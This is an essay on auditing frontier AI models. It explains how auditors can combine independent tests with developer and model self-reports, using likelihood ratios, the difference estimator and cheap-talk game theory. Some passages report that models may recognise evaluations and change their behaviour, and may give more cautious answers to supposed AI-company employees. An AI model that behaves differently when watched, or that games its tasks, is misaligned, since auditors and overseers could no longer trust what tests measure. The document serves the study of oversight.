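# Combining independent testing with self-reports in auditing frontier AI models

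## What an auditor can test and what it has to be told

In an audit of an AI model, someone outside the company that built it checks how the model behaves and whether the company's claims about it are true. Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, such as OpenAI's Astra today. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) includes models up to a year behind the state of the art. No law yet requires companies to submit frontier models to outside evaluation, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), though on 29 September 2026 executives of six large companies pledged at the White House to work with an independent auditor or evaluator.

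An auditor can measure things itself or rely on what the company and its model tell it. Measurement is slow and expensive, and it reaches only a small part of what matters. Statements are quick to collect and can cover almost anything, but the company or the model may gain from making a false one. The question is whether an audit should combine the two.

### Who knows what

The developer, the company that trains the model, knows the most about it. It has the training data, records of the computing power used, incident reports and the results of its own tests, published or not. It also knows which models exist. As Brundage and colleagues point out, a frontier developer usually has several, including saved versions from different stages of training, research models that are never released, variants for particular customers, and internal tools with wider permissions than the public product.

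An auditor is an outside party that judges a developer's claims or a model's behaviour. One example is SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests what models can do in biology. An auditor knows its own test results and may know how rival models did on the same tests. For other information, it depends on the documents, interviews and system access that the developer grants, and sometimes it also depends on the developer's money. Customers, insurers and regulators know less than the auditor or the developer because they see only what those two publish.

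The model is a third possible source, because it can produce statements about its own conduct. Neither the developer nor the auditor can look up whether those statements are accurate.

### The vocabulary, with one example

Suppose a developer is about to release a model for programming work. The developer tells an auditor that the model deletes users' files without permission in at most one task in 10,000.

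That figure is a self-report, a statement by the audited party about itself. It is also a developer report, because it comes from the company. If the auditor asks the model whether it ever deletes files without permission, the answer is a model report. A confession is a separate answer that a model gives, on request, about whether it broke its instructions. For instance, after a task, the model might answer that it emptied a folder it had been told to leave alone. An independent test is a measurement that the auditor designs or runs itself, or can fully reproduce. Here the auditor might write 300 programming tasks, run the model on them and count the deletions.

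If the developer hands over the logs behind its figure and the auditor recounts them, the figure becomes verified information because an outsider has checked it. An assurance that no manager pressed staff to leave bad runs out of the logs remains unverified because it rests on the speaker's word. Accounting papers call verified information hard and unverified information soft. Unverified statements also differ in whether the speaker faces consequences if they are false. A chief executive's signed, formal statement that the logs are complete is an attestation if others can hold the executive to account for it. An engineer's remark in a meeting that the team cares about users' data is cheap talk, meaning that it takes no effort to make, nobody can check it and it carries no penalty if false.

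The reporter's and the auditor's interests diverge when the reporter gains from the auditor believing something false. The developer in the example would sell more if the auditor accepted a rate of one in 10,000 when the real rate was one in 100. An auditor worried about this can commit in advance to an audit rule that sets which reports it will test and with what probability. It might promise to recount one in ten batches of logs, picked at random, and every batch that involves a customer's database.

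The last term is the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable a piece of evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false. Suppose the auditor's 300 tasks produce no deletions. The probability of this result is about 97% if the true rate is one in 10,000, and about 5% if it is one in 100. The ratio is therefore about 20, which is quite strong evidence for the developer's claim over that particular alternative. Evidence with a ratio of 1 should not change anyone's view of the claim. The developer's own assurance has a ratio of 1 if every developer would give it regardless of the true rate.

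### Three groups of facts

An auditor can settle some facts by testing. The clearest case is a given model's score on a given set of tasks, with given tools and a given time limit, which the auditor can measure by running the tasks. The auditor still relies on the developer's assurance that the tested model is the one customers will get, but with more access, auditors can check this too. Brundage and colleagues propose statistical signatures for matching the tested model to the deployed one.

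Tests can only partly establish some other facts, mainly how often a model misbehaves in use. An auditor can measure a rate on its own tasks, but behaviour in use also depends on the filters around the model, its tools, its memory of earlier sessions and what people ask of it, and the developer can change most of these within hours. Tests also only partly establish the upper limit of a dangerous capability. A model that fails at a cyberattack in a three-week evaluation may succeed for someone who prompts it more skilfully, so a failed attempt is weaker evidence that the model lacks the capability than a successful attempt is that it has it.

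An auditor learns other facts mainly from the developer or its records, such as what data went into training, whether the company ran other large training runs, how it uses unreleased models internally, what incidents it has had, and who approved the release over whose objections. Questioning the public product will not reveal a second model that the company keeps internal. Some of these facts leave records that an auditor can inspect, but intentions often do not. *Management Representations*, an archived standard from the PCAOB, the US board that oversees company audits, gives an example from financial auditing. When a company plans to close a line of business and the auditor cannot corroborate the plan by other means, the auditor obtains a written statement of management's intent.

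What falls into each group depends on the auditor's access and funding. Brundage and colleagues describe four levels of assurance. At the lowest, an auditor spends a few weeks with access to the system and takes the company's statements largely at face value. At the next, the auditor spends months, reproduces a sample of the company's own tests, reads internal documents and bases its conclusions mainly on direct evidence. The top two levels would add continuous monitoring and an accounting of all computing power, so an outsider could check the claim "we ran no other large training runs". Their cost estimates, which they call very uncertain, range from \$300,000–\$600,000 for the lowest level to several million dollars a year for the top two. In January 2026 they judged the third level very difficult at best and the fourth infeasible.

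### Why tests alone fall short

Those 300 clean tasks are strong evidence against a deletion rate of one in 100, but they barely distinguish one in 10,000 from one in 1,000, because the likelihood ratio between those two rates is only about 1.3. For a model with millions of users, the higher of those two rates would mean many more lost files. To have a 95% chance of seeing even one deletion when the true rate is one in 10,000, the auditor would need about 30,000 independent tasks, all typical of real use.

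Auditors rarely have enough time. SecureBio agreed with OpenAI on five business days to evaluate Astra before release and reduced the scope of its work to fit, but it got only four, according to the nonprofit's disclosure, reported by NPR. According to AEF-1, a voluntary standard for the conditions of such work, evaluations often need 20 business days or more. Auditors' access is also limited. Brundage and colleagues found that at the end of 2025 most outside evaluators had only the access of an ordinary user. Some newer agreements allow much more. An auditor who can test only the flagship product may assess it correctly and still miss a riskier system elsewhere in the company.

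Test results also transfer poorly to the real world. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the loss of human control over AI, told NPR that it is very hard to make results informative outside the specific settings of the test. This becomes harder when evaluators move from a single model to systems of several models acting on their own. Even so, Mallen thinks testing has produced fairly strong evidence that current models do not game their tasks in pursuit of long-term goals.

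A model may also recognise that it is being tested, a problem with no close equivalent in the testing of bridges or drugs. According to *EvalDetectBench* (2026), which introduces a benchmark for this ability, a model may behave well because it detects an evaluation, or badly because it detects that its actions in a simulation have no consequences. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), citing an Anthropic document, reports that an outside evaluator declined to issue an alignment assessment of a frontier model because the model stated too often that it was being evaluated.

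It is unsettled how much a model's recognition of a test distorts the results. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites work by Knecht and colleagues, who found that when reasoning models (those that write out intermediate steps before answering) state that they are in a test, it has little effect on their behaviour. This finding is less reassuring about recognition that models do not put into words. In August 2026 researchers at Transluce, a nonprofit AI lab, gave models the same tasks while varying the identity of the user. Average effects were small, but models tended to give more cautious answers to supposed employees of AI companies. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, told Jacek Krywko in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* (2026) that older models sometimes revealed in their written reasoning that they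 had recognised the person, but that this is no longer visible in newer ones. Sensitivity to the user differs from recognition of a test, but it could still affect an audit because the auditor is also a user.

One remedy is to sample the model's work in ordinary use, which again relies on the developer's logs. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, favours sampling when the model has no sign that it is being watched. Steinhardt objects that random samples of past use do not let an auditor anticipate new problems. Both points seem right, and both mean that an auditor needs more than its own tests.

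### Why reports alone fall short

A developer can mislead readers without saying anything false, for example by running ten evaluations and publishing only the four that went well, or by reporting a score without saying how much help the model had. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Yang et al., 2025) scored 20 evaluation reports from 2023 to 2025 on how fully they disclosed the context of their evaluations, from 0 (nothing) to 2 (comprehensive). The reports averaged 1.25 on what the evaluators tested, but only 0.35 on access and resources and 0.15 on integrity, which includes how the evaluators were chosen and who paid them. These scores measure disclosure, not the quality of the testing. The sample also includes reports by outside evaluators, so not every omission comes from a developer with something to hide, but a reader still can't tell whether a given omission is harmless or makes the results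 look better.

Honest error may well be more common than deception. Developers do not fully understand the systems they build, and a close-knit team can talk itself out of its doubts. A company that cannot account for all of its computing power may be hiding a training run, or may just keep poor records. Brundage and colleagues treat error and deception separately because audits at their two lower levels of assurance can catch a good deal of sloppiness but are unlikely to catch a company that sets out to deceive.

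Developers also gain from looking safe. A good report brings customers and keeps a release on schedule, and the same commercial pressure can lead internal safety teams to narrow their scope or sign off early. Brundage and colleagues cite the Boeing 737 MAX disasters as a warning about excessive self-certification. They add that if nobody checks, a careless developer can make the same claims as a careful one at lower cost, so the market does not reward the careful one.

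### Three positions

When an auditor has test results alongside statements it cannot check, it can do broadly three things with those statements.

An auditor can base its verdict only on verified information, using unverified statements just to decide where to look. A developer then can't improve the verdict with an unchecked falsehood, readers know that the verdict rests on checked information, and the auditor doesn't have to guess at anyone's honesty. But with present access, the audit would omit many facts about training and internal use, and so much of what matters most. Defenders of this approach reply that admitting a gap is safer than filling it with assurances, and that it gives outsiders a reason to demand better access. If a company refuses access without good reason, the auditor can also draw an adverse inference from the refusal.

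An auditor can use both measured findings and the developer's statements but report them separately and label each. This keeps all the evidence while letting a reader who distrusts the company ignore its statements. Explicit assurance levels come close to this approach, because they let readers see which assumptions remain untested. So do the audit cards that Staufer and colleagues propose, a structured format for the context, assumptions and limits of an evaluation. The objection is that whoever decides whether to release, buy or insure the model must combine the two kinds of evidence anyway, so separating them leaves the hardest judgement to people who know less than the auditor does.

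An auditor can also merge all the evidence into one judgement, giving each item the weight it deserves, as financial auditors do. Under PCAOB's *AS 1105*, the current US standard on audit evidence, all the information an auditor uses to reach its conclusions counts as evidence and contributes to a single opinion. Evidence the auditor obtains directly ranks above evidence it obtains indirectly, questioning company staff is never sufficient by itself, and gathering more evidence of the same poor kind does not make up for its quality. Under the older standard on representations, if other evidence contradicts a statement by management, the auditor must consider whether it can still rely on management's other statements.

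Merging test results and self-reports into one verdict makes the fullest use of what the auditor knows, but it can hide a weak assurance inside a confident conclusion. Financial auditors weigh evidence under professional standards and an oversight board, and they still missed the frauds at Enron and Wirecard. Auditors of frontier models have very little in the way of standards or oversight so far. Those who would merge the two kinds of evidence and those who would exclude self-reports can agree that direct measurement deserves more trust than a company's word. They disagree about whether anyone can assign a defensible likelihood ratio to an unchecked statement from someone who wants it believed.

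## How to weight many reports against a few tests

A likelihood ratio is easiest to defend when a developer makes mistakes in its reports but gains nothing from them. Such a developer may lose logs, miscount or test under unusual conditions, but it does not distort its figures to win approval. Statisticians have long known how to combine many imprecise measurements, like these reports, with a few precise ones. Real developers do have something to gain from misreporting, so this case shows roughly the most that reports can add to independent tests.

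### A yes-or-no claim

Take again the developer's claim of one deletion in 10,000 tasks, and suppose the only alternative is one in 100. Before seeing any evidence, the auditor gives the claim a 20% chance, which is odds of 1 to 4. Bayes' rule then says:

$$\text{final odds} = \text{prior odds} \times \text{ratio of the test} \times \text{ratio of the report}$$

The ratio of about 20 from the auditor's 300 clean tasks moves the odds to 5 to 1, or a probability of 83%. To weigh the developer's report, the auditor needs to know how often developers get such figures wrong. Suppose past audits suggest that developers report a low rate 90% of the time when their model has the low rate and 30% of the time when it has the high rate. The mistaken reports occur because the developers' logging scripts miss some kinds of deletion. The report's ratio is then 0.9 divided by 0.3, or 3. This is much smaller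 than the test's ratio, but an honest report with these errors still raises the odds to about 15 to 1 and the probability to 94%.

Multiplying the ratios is only correct if the test and the report err independently. Suppose the auditor borrowed the developer's script to count deletions in its own 300 tasks. If the script cannot detect deletions, both results come out clean whatever the model does. With a true rate of one in 100, the chance of two clean results is then 30%, not 30% of 5%. With a true rate of one in 10,000, it is about 87%. The auditor's test has added nothing to the report, so the joint ratio is only 2.9 and the probability of the claim is 42% instead of 94%. To avoid this mistake, the auditor should ask how much more probable the report is if the claim is true, *given the test result it already has*.

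Other shared errors are harder to spot. The developer and the auditor may use the same AI grader, the same definition of failure, or a public benchmark whose answers leaked into the training data. Several reports by one developer can also share an error, so ten figures from one logging system shouldn't count as ten pieces of evidence. Lin and Lin (2026), in *Balance of Benchmarks*, measured how much such double counting affects rankings based on developers' published scores. They collected 5,371 scores on 148 benchmarks and entered some benchmarks more than once. Models moved by 1.95 places on average when every entry counted equally, but by only 0.63 places when benchmarks with similar descriptions shared their weight. Similar descriptions are at best a rough guide to shared errors, because two benchmarks on the same subject can still have separate errors.

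### A single quantity

When the auditor wants a number instead of a yes or no, it can average the test and the report, weighting each by its precision, which is one divided by its error variance. If $T$ is the test result, $R$ the reported figure, and $\sigma_T$ and $\sigma_R$ their typical errors, the estimate is:

$$\hat\theta = \frac{T/\sigma_T^2 + R/\sigma_R^2}{1/\sigma_T^2 + 1/\sigma_R^2}$$

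Suppose the auditor measures a failure rate of 5% with a typical error of 2 points, and the developer reports 2% with a typical error of 1 point. The precisions are 0.25 and 1, so the report gets 80% of the weight. The combined estimate is 2.6%, with a typical error of 0.9 points, which is slightly better than either source alone. These weights give the smallest possible error if the two sources err independently and neither is biased.

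$\sigma_R$ is hard to choose. A developer that ran 100,000 tasks can truthfully publish a sampling error below 0.05 points. If the auditor used that figure in the formula, its own test would get less than a thousandth of the weight. But sampling error may be the smallest error in the developer's result. The developer's tasks may be easier than real use, or its script may miss deletions, and running more tasks reduces neither error. If such errors push every report in the same direction, precision weighting carries that bias into the combined estimate. The auditor therefore has to find out the size and direction of the reports' errors, and the obvious way is to test some of the things the developer has reported on.

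### Many quantities

Suppose a developer reports the model's failure rate in each of 2,000 settings, where a setting is a combination of task type, tools and permissions. The auditor can afford to test 100 of them and draws those at random. The *difference estimator* takes the mean of all the reports and adds the mean of test minus report in the sample:

$$\hat\theta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} R_i + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i \in S}(T_i - R_i)$$

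Here $N$ is 2,000, $n$ is 100 and $S$ is the set of tested settings. If the reports average 2% and the tests average 1.5 percentage points higher than the matching reports, the estimate is 3.5%.

The auditor can make this correction without knowing why the developer's figures are too low or judging the developer's character. Because the auditor drew the sample at random, the average difference in the sample is an unbiased estimate of the average difference across all 2,000 settings.

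The reports also remove some of the error that comes from sampling settings at random. Suppose the reports average 2.3% for the 100 sampled settings but only 2% for the full list, which suggests that the sampled settings are slightly worse than usual. If the tests average 3.8%, an auditor with only the tests would conclude that the model fails 3.8% of the time. The difference estimator subtracts the 0.3-point gap between the two report averages and arrives at 3.5%.

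The gain in precision depends on how much the differences vary. Suppose the test results have a spread (standard deviation) of 18 points, because the model fails almost always in a few settings and almost never in the rest. The standard error of a mean is the spread divided by the square root of the number of tests, so tests alone give 18/10, or 1.8 points. If the differences have a spread of only 10 points, the difference estimator has a standard error of 1.0 point. To reach 1.0 with tests alone, the auditor would need about 18², or 324, tests. The reports have saved it 224. (These figures leave out a small gain from having tested 5% of a finite list.)

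Rare, large errors can make this calculation misleading. Suppose the whole gap of 1.5 points came from 30 settings where the model always fails but the developer recorded no failures. A random sample of 100 settings would miss all 30 about one time in five. In that case, the auditor would find no differences, estimate a failure rate of 2% and calculate a standard error of zero. An auditor who finds no discrepancies in 100 tests should instead report, with 95% confidence, that the developer misreported no more than about 3% of the settings. If the model always fails in those settings, the true average failure rate could be about 5%.

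### Reports that make the estimate worse

The differences can also vary *more* than the test results do. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) gives the relevant identity:

$$\mathrm{Var}(T-R) = \mathrm{Var}(T) + \mathrm{Var}(R) - 2\,\mathrm{Cov}(T,R)$$

Reports therefore help only if their covariance with the tests is more than half their own variance. Suppose the reports have a spread of 20 points and a correlation of 0.3 with the tests. The differences between the reports and the tests then have a spread of about 22.5 points, and the standard error is 2.25, compared with 1.8 for tests alone, so the auditor would have done better to ignore the reports.

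The remedy is to multiply every report by a coefficient, $\lambda$:

$$\hat\theta_\lambda = \frac{\lambda}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} R_i + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i \in S}(T_i - \lambda R_i)$$

With $\lambda$ at 1 this is the difference estimator, and with $\lambda$ at 0 it is the plain average of the tests. The estimate is unbiased for any $\lambda$ fixed in advance. When reports greatly outnumber tests, the best $\lambda$ is the covariance of tests and reports divided by the variance of the reports. If the reports are uncorrelated with the tests, the best $\lambda$ is 0. In the example it is 0.27, which lowers the standard error to 1.7 points, a small gain equivalent to about ten extra tests.

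If the auditor uses the best coefficient and has many more reports than tests, the reports can reduce the number of tests needed by a fraction equal to the square of the correlation between reports and test results. A correlation of 0.8 reduces the number by 64%, and a correlation of 0.3 reduces it by 9%. An auditor who can roughly estimate the correlation from earlier audits can therefore work out beforehand whether 2,000 reports are worth collecting.

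The auditor has to estimate the coefficient from the sample it has tested, and with few tests, errors in that estimate can reduce precision by more than the reports increase it. *PPI++* (Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic, 2023) states that intervals with a fitted coefficient "always improve on classical intervals using only the labeled data", but *No Free Lunch* (Mani, Xu and colleagues, 2025) showed that this guarantee holds only as the number of tests becomes large. For normally distributed data, reports improve the estimate only if their correlation with the tests exceeds $1/\sqrt{n-2}$, which is 0.10 for 100 tests and 0.24 for 20.

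Mani and colleagues found that using the same tests to fit the coefficient and to estimate the failure rate biases the estimate and can make the error bars too narrow. The auditor can avoid both problems by fitting the coefficient on one half of the sample, estimating the rate on the other half, then swapping the halves and averaging the results. Splitting the sample this way raises the required correlation to 0.14 for 100 tests and 0.35 for 20. These thresholds are only a guide, because failure rates rarely follow a bell curve. An auditor with 20 tests probably shouldn't use them to decide how far to trust the reports unless it already has reason to think the reports are fairly good.

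### From ledgers to language models

Financial auditors have long used the difference estimator on company ledgers. Suppose a ledger lists 10,000 invoices and the auditor checks a random 200 against contracts and payments. If the ledger overstates the checked invoices by \$3 on average, the auditor reduces the total by \$30,000. A small random sample can miss rare, large errors, so auditors often use monetary-unit sampling, which gives every dollar in the ledger the same chance of selection and so makes large items more likely to be checked. This method is good at catching large overstated items but much weaker at finding items the company has understated or left out.

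The International Atomic Energy Agency uses the same arithmetic to check that countries are not diverting nuclear material to weapons. A plant's operator declares how much uranium or plutonium each container holds, and inspectors measure a random sample of containers. They scale up the differences between the declared and measured amounts to the whole inventory, and use the result to correct the operator's account of how much material is missing. They also separate random errors from systematic ones, because random weighing errors tend to cancel out over many containers, while a scale that reads slightly heavy adds an error in the same direction every time. Similarly, if an AI auditor's grader is too lenient, running more tests with that grader will not correct the error.

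*Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) brought the idea to machine learning. A biologist may have a few protein structures from laboratory experiments and a huge number predicted by an AI system. Prediction-powered inference uses the experiments to correct the predictions, because treating the predictions as facts risks bias and ignoring them wastes information. For an average, it is identical to the difference estimator, as Angelopoulos and colleagues note. They extended the approach to medians, other quantiles and regression coefficients, and proved that the resulting confidence intervals are valid without any assumption about how good the predictions are. Their interval also allows for predictions that cover only a sample of the population, an allowance that an auditor with a report on every setting does not need.

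AI researchers then applied the method to their own evaluations, where human judgements cost much more than an AI grader's. *AutoEval Done Right* (2024) combined a small set of human labels with a large set of AI labels, and warned that the AI labels may not be trustworthy, especially for certifying a model's worst-case safety. *Adaptive Prediction-Powered AutoEval with Reliability and Efficiency Guarantees* (2025) introduced a version that adjusts how much it relies on the AI grader as evidence about the grader's quality accumulates, with guarantees that hold for small samples. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) used the estimator with an adjustable coefficient to compare automatic metrics by how much human work each can replace.

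Unlike a developer, an AI grader treats checked and unchecked items alike, and the proof depends on this. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) stresses that the intervals are valid only if the predictions come from a process independent of the data used for the correction.

### When the developer knows the sample

In the example with 2,000 settings, the true average failure rate is 3.5%. Suppose the developer learns which 100 settings the auditor will test before handing over its reports. It reports the truth for those 100 and leaves the other figures too low. Every test matches its report, so the average difference is zero and the estimate stays at about 2%. The calculated standard error is also zero, because the differences don't vary. Fitting a coefficient doesn't help, because the reports match the tests perfectly within the sample and the coefficient comes out at 1, which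 means full trust in the reports. If the auditor had ignored the reports, its 100 tests would still have given an unbiased estimate of the true 3.5%, with a standard error of 1.8 percentage points.

A developer can cause this failure without meaning to deceive anyone. If the auditor asks for documents on 100 specific settings, a conscientious team may recheck its figures for those settings before sending the documents. If the team also fixes the model's failures in those settings, the tests no longer represent the other 1,900, and an estimate based on the tests alone is wrong too.

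The main safeguard is for the developer to hand over all 2,000 reports before the auditor draws the sample. The auditor should draw it by a random procedure that the developer cannot predict or influence. Nuclear inspectors work in this order, choosing containers from a list that the operator has already submitted. The auditor could also have a third party hold a dated copy of the reports, so that nobody can revise them after the draw.

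The auditor's measurements must also be genuine. If the auditor can reach the model only through the developer's servers, the developer could answer a query with the model's response to some other input. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, simulated this with 1,500 small classifiers (models that sort inputs into categories). Access to the classifiers' inner layers, especially the early ones, was decisive for detecting the substitution. In a separate simulation without deception, an auditor estimated how differently a classifier treats two groups of people, and additional queries and computing power helped more than deeper access. These classifiers are far simpler than frontier models, but the same contrast plausibly holds for both. Buying 224 more tests would reduce random error but do little to protect against a developer who controls the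 answers.

### What reruns of published scores have found

To choose a weight for developers' reports, an auditor needs a record of how past reports compared with tests. The best public record is the set of benchmark scores that developers published and someone else reran, but there are few of these. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) collected about 102,000 results and found that only one party had reported a score for 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs. *The novelty exposed* (2026) examined 40 technical reports on open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and found that only eight included any third-party evaluation.

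On simple question sets, reruns largely reproduce the published scores. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, compared published and rerun scores on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 hard multiple-choice science questions, for eight models, each from a different developer.

| Model | Published score (%) | Epoch AI's rerun (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.7 | 84.5 | +1.2 |
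| Opus 4.1 | 74.9 | 73.2 | +1.7 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5 | 71.7 | −0.2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8 | 67.0 | +2.8 |
| Grok 4 | 87.5 | 87.0 | +0.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4 | 84.8 | +1.6 |
| Qwen 3 | 71.1 | 70.7 | +0.4 |
| Mistral Large | 48.6 | 51.3 | −2.7 |

None of the gaps is statistically significant, and Epoch AI concluded that systematic overestimation is rare. The Mistral figure comes from a third party whose result the company endorsed, so it is weak evidence about self-reporting. For six of the other seven models, the published score is slightly higher than the rerun score. Epoch AI's test would probably not detect a small, consistent bias. Its standard errors of 2 to 3 points mostly reflect chance in which 198 questions are in the set. But the developers and Epoch AI used the same questions, so much of that chance variation cancels out when one score is subtracted from the other.

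*dQwen3.5* (2026), which introduces a family of language models, reports similarly small gaps. To check their own evaluation code, the models' developers reran the tests behind 18 published scores of competing models. The median gap was about 2 points, but two coding scores differed by about 13. One model's score on the coding benchmark HumanEval was 57.9 as published and 44.5 in the rerun. The developers traced both large gaps to the original evaluation scripts, which generated or processed the answers differently.

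Differences in set-up can easily produce gaps of this size, particularly when a model acts as an agent, using tools over many steps. Such a model needs a scaffold, the software that gives it instructions and tools. According to Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard*, changing only the scaffold moved scores on the programming benchmark SWE-bench Verified by up to 11% for GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking. The company MiniMax reported a difference of 23 percentage points on another agent benchmark, depending on which interface testers used to reach its model. Companies that host open models sometimes cut answers short or return errors, which a careless evaluator may count as wrong answers. So the independent score is not always the better one. If an auditor tests a model with a poor scaffold, the difference estimator will spread that error over all 2,000 settings.

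These findings suggest giving different kinds of scores different weights. An auditor might assume a typical error of about 2 points for a published score on a simple question set and about 10 points for one on an agent benchmark. Weighting each score by the inverse square of its error would give the agent score one twenty-fifth the weight of the question-set score. Anyone who pools scores from several sources chooses weights, even if only by weighting them all equally. Epoch AI, for example, combines its own runs, outside leaderboards and developer-reported scores in its index.

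Auditors often cannot tell afterwards whether a gap between scores comes from the test set-up or from misreporting. Reuel and colleagues found that scores differed by more than 5% in 94 of 181 cases where several organisations had reported the same measure. Only 7.2% of all pairings with more than one reporting party exceeded that threshold, so the rate depends heavily on which cases are counted. The threshold also makes no allowance for chance. For 180 pairings with both a developer's score and an outsider's, the developers' records contained none of the basic settings needed to repeat the run, while the outsiders' contained 16.6% of them on average. Stanford HAI's finding in the *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) that independent testing "does not always confirm what developers report" is therefore compatible with much of the reporting being honest.

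*Toward a better evaluations ecosystem* proposes a way to separate the two causes. An outside auditor would run each benchmark twice, once with the company's tools and once with a standard set-up, and report both scores. Suppose a company publishes a score of 80%, and the auditor gets 79% with the company's tools and 68% with the standard set-up. The difference in set-up then accounts for 11 points of the 12-point gap between the published score and the standard one, leaving at most 1 point for misreporting, honest mistakes and chance.

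An accurate score can still mislead if it comes from a different model than the one released. In 2025 Meta admitted to promoting benchmark scores for a different version of a model than the one it had given developers, according to a press report that BusinessGhana republished as *OpenAI’s o3 AI model scores lower*. An auditor who reran the benchmark on the released model would find a gap, but could not explain it by checking the scaffold or the arithmetic.

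A developer's choice of benchmarks can also mislead. In April 2026 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, and reproduced DeepSeek's published score on GPQA Diamond (CAISI, 2026). Yet DeepSeek's selection of benchmarks put the model level with American models released about two months earlier, while CAISI's selection put it level with GPT-5, which was about eight months old. On PortBench, a non-public programming test, V4 Pro scored 44% and Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored 60%. CAISI could also have chosen benchmarks to suit its government, but it says it committed to its overall suite in advance. A difference estimator applied to DeepSeek's list might have changed almost nothing, because it can only correct figures for settings on the list. The auditor therefore has to draw up the list itself or check what the developer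 left off.

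## What an unverifiable report conveys when interests diverge

An auditor can correct a developer's figures by testing a random sample, but it can't do this for facts it has no way to test, such as how a company uses a model it has never released. It then has only the company's statement and whatever it knows about the company's reasons for making it. How much the auditor can learn from the statement depends on what keeps the company from exaggerating. The company may not want the auditor to overrate it by too much, it may be honest, or exaggerating may harm it. Economists have analyzed each of these cases.

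### A developer that wants to look slightly safer

Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, analysed cheap talk between two parties whose interests partly agree. In an audit version of their game, a model's safety is a number from 0 to 1, with every value equally likely beforehand, and only the developer knows it. The auditor hears the developer's statement and estimates the number as the average of the values it still considers possible. The developer wants this estimate to be too high by exactly $b$, its bias, and dislikes a miss in either direction. With a bias of 0.1, a developer whose model has a safety of 0.5 wants the auditor to estimate 0.6.

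Such a developer can't credibly report its exact number. It would report 0.6 if the auditor took figures at face value, and 0.7 if the auditor learned to subtract 0.1. Subtracting more wouldn't help, because the developer can raise its report by the same amount without penalty.

A coarser statement can still be credible. Crawford and Sobel showed that in equilibrium, where neither side gains by changing its behaviour while the other keeps to its own, the developer splits the scale into intervals and reveals only which one its model is in. (Kono and Kandori (2021) found errors in part of the original proof but confirmed the theorem.)

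The boundaries follow from one condition, which Wolitzky (2024), in *Lecture 4*, sets out for this example. A developer exactly on a boundary $t_i$ must be indifferent between claiming the interval below and the interval above. The auditor would settle on the midpoint of whichever interval the developer claims, so the two midpoints must lie equally far from the developer's target, $t_i + b$:

$$\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{t_{i-1}+t_i}{2}+\frac{t_i+t_{i+1}}{2}\right)=t_i+b$$

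Rearranging gives:

$$(t_{i+1}-t_i)=(t_i-t_{i-1})+4b$$

Each interval is therefore $4b$ longer than the one below it. With a bias of 0.1, two intervals have lengths $x$ and $x+0.4$, which add up to 1 when $x$ is 0.3. A third interval would not fit, because the extra lengths alone, 0.4 and 0.8, would add up to 1.2. The developer can convey only "below 0.3" or "above 0.3". The auditor then believes 0.15 or 0.65. A developer at exactly 0.3 wants the auditor to believe 0.4, which is 0.25 away from both.

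That one coarse statement is worth a good deal. A value that is equally likely anywhere in an interval of length $L$ has a variance of $L^2/12$, so the auditor starts with a variance of 1/12, or 0.083. The model falls in each interval with a probability equal to the interval's length, so the average variance after the statement is $(0.3^3+0.7^3)/12$, or 0.031. The same arithmetic for other biases gives:

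| Bias | Distinct statements | Width of lowest interval | Width of highest interval | Remaining variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.02 | 0.26 | 0.003 |
| 0.05 | 3 | 0.13 | 0.53 | 0.016 |
| 0.10 | 2 | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.031 |
| 0.20 | 2 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.061 |
| 0.25 or more | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.083 |

From a bias of 0.25 upwards, the lower interval has no length left and the statement conveys nothing.

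Bad news is always more precise than good news. Suppose a developer is at 0.25 and wants the auditor to believe 0.35. If it admits to being below 0.3, the auditor believes 0.15, which is 0.20 too low. If it claims to be above 0.3, the auditor believes 0.65, which is 0.30 too high, so the developer prefers the admission. If it could instead claim to be "between 0.3 and 0.5", the auditor would believe 0.4, which is only 0.05 too high, and the developer would make that false claim. Good news is therefore credible only when it is so broad that a slightly worse developer who claimed it would make the auditor believe a higher number than that developer wants. In *Cheap Talk*, a Stanford lecture on company disclosure, Smith compares this to a manager who says that a project is going well and gives no details.

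The auditor's beliefs are correct on average, since 0.15 and 0.65, weighted by how often each occurs, average to the true mean of 0.5. The bias only makes the report less informative, which hurts the developer too. In this game the developer's expected loss is the remaining variance plus $b^2$, or 0.041 at a bias of 0.1. If it could bind itself to report the exact truth, its loss would be just $b^2$, or 0.01. A developer with a known, moderate bias would therefore benefit from a way to prove its figures.

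These variances are the best the two parties can achieve. Even if their interests are identical, there is always another equilibrium in which the developer talks at random and the auditor ignores it. Crawford and Sobel favoured the most informative equilibrium because both parties prefer it before the developer learns its number. Wolitzky adds that a developer with the worst possible model, whose number is 0, should be able to confess to it. With a bias of 0.1, this developer wants the auditor to believe 0.1. An auditor who ignored all statements would believe 0.5, so the developer would rather confess and have the auditor believe 0. In the equilibrium with two statements, the auditor believes 0.15, which the developer prefers to confessing.

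### When the developer always wants a higher rating

The argument so far applies only to developers that would turn down a rating higher than their model deserves. Some might, because if a hospital trusts a model too much and a patient comes to harm, the lawsuit may cost the developer more than the sale earned. But many developers would accept any rating above the truth, and Smith proves in two lines that their statements can't distinguish safe models from unsafe ones. If two statements led to different beliefs, every developer would make the one that led to the more favorable belief, whether or not its model was safe. *Signaling Games* (2007) applies the same reasoning to job applicants. If claiming to be skilled costs nothing and always raises the wage, all applicants claim it and all receive the same wage.

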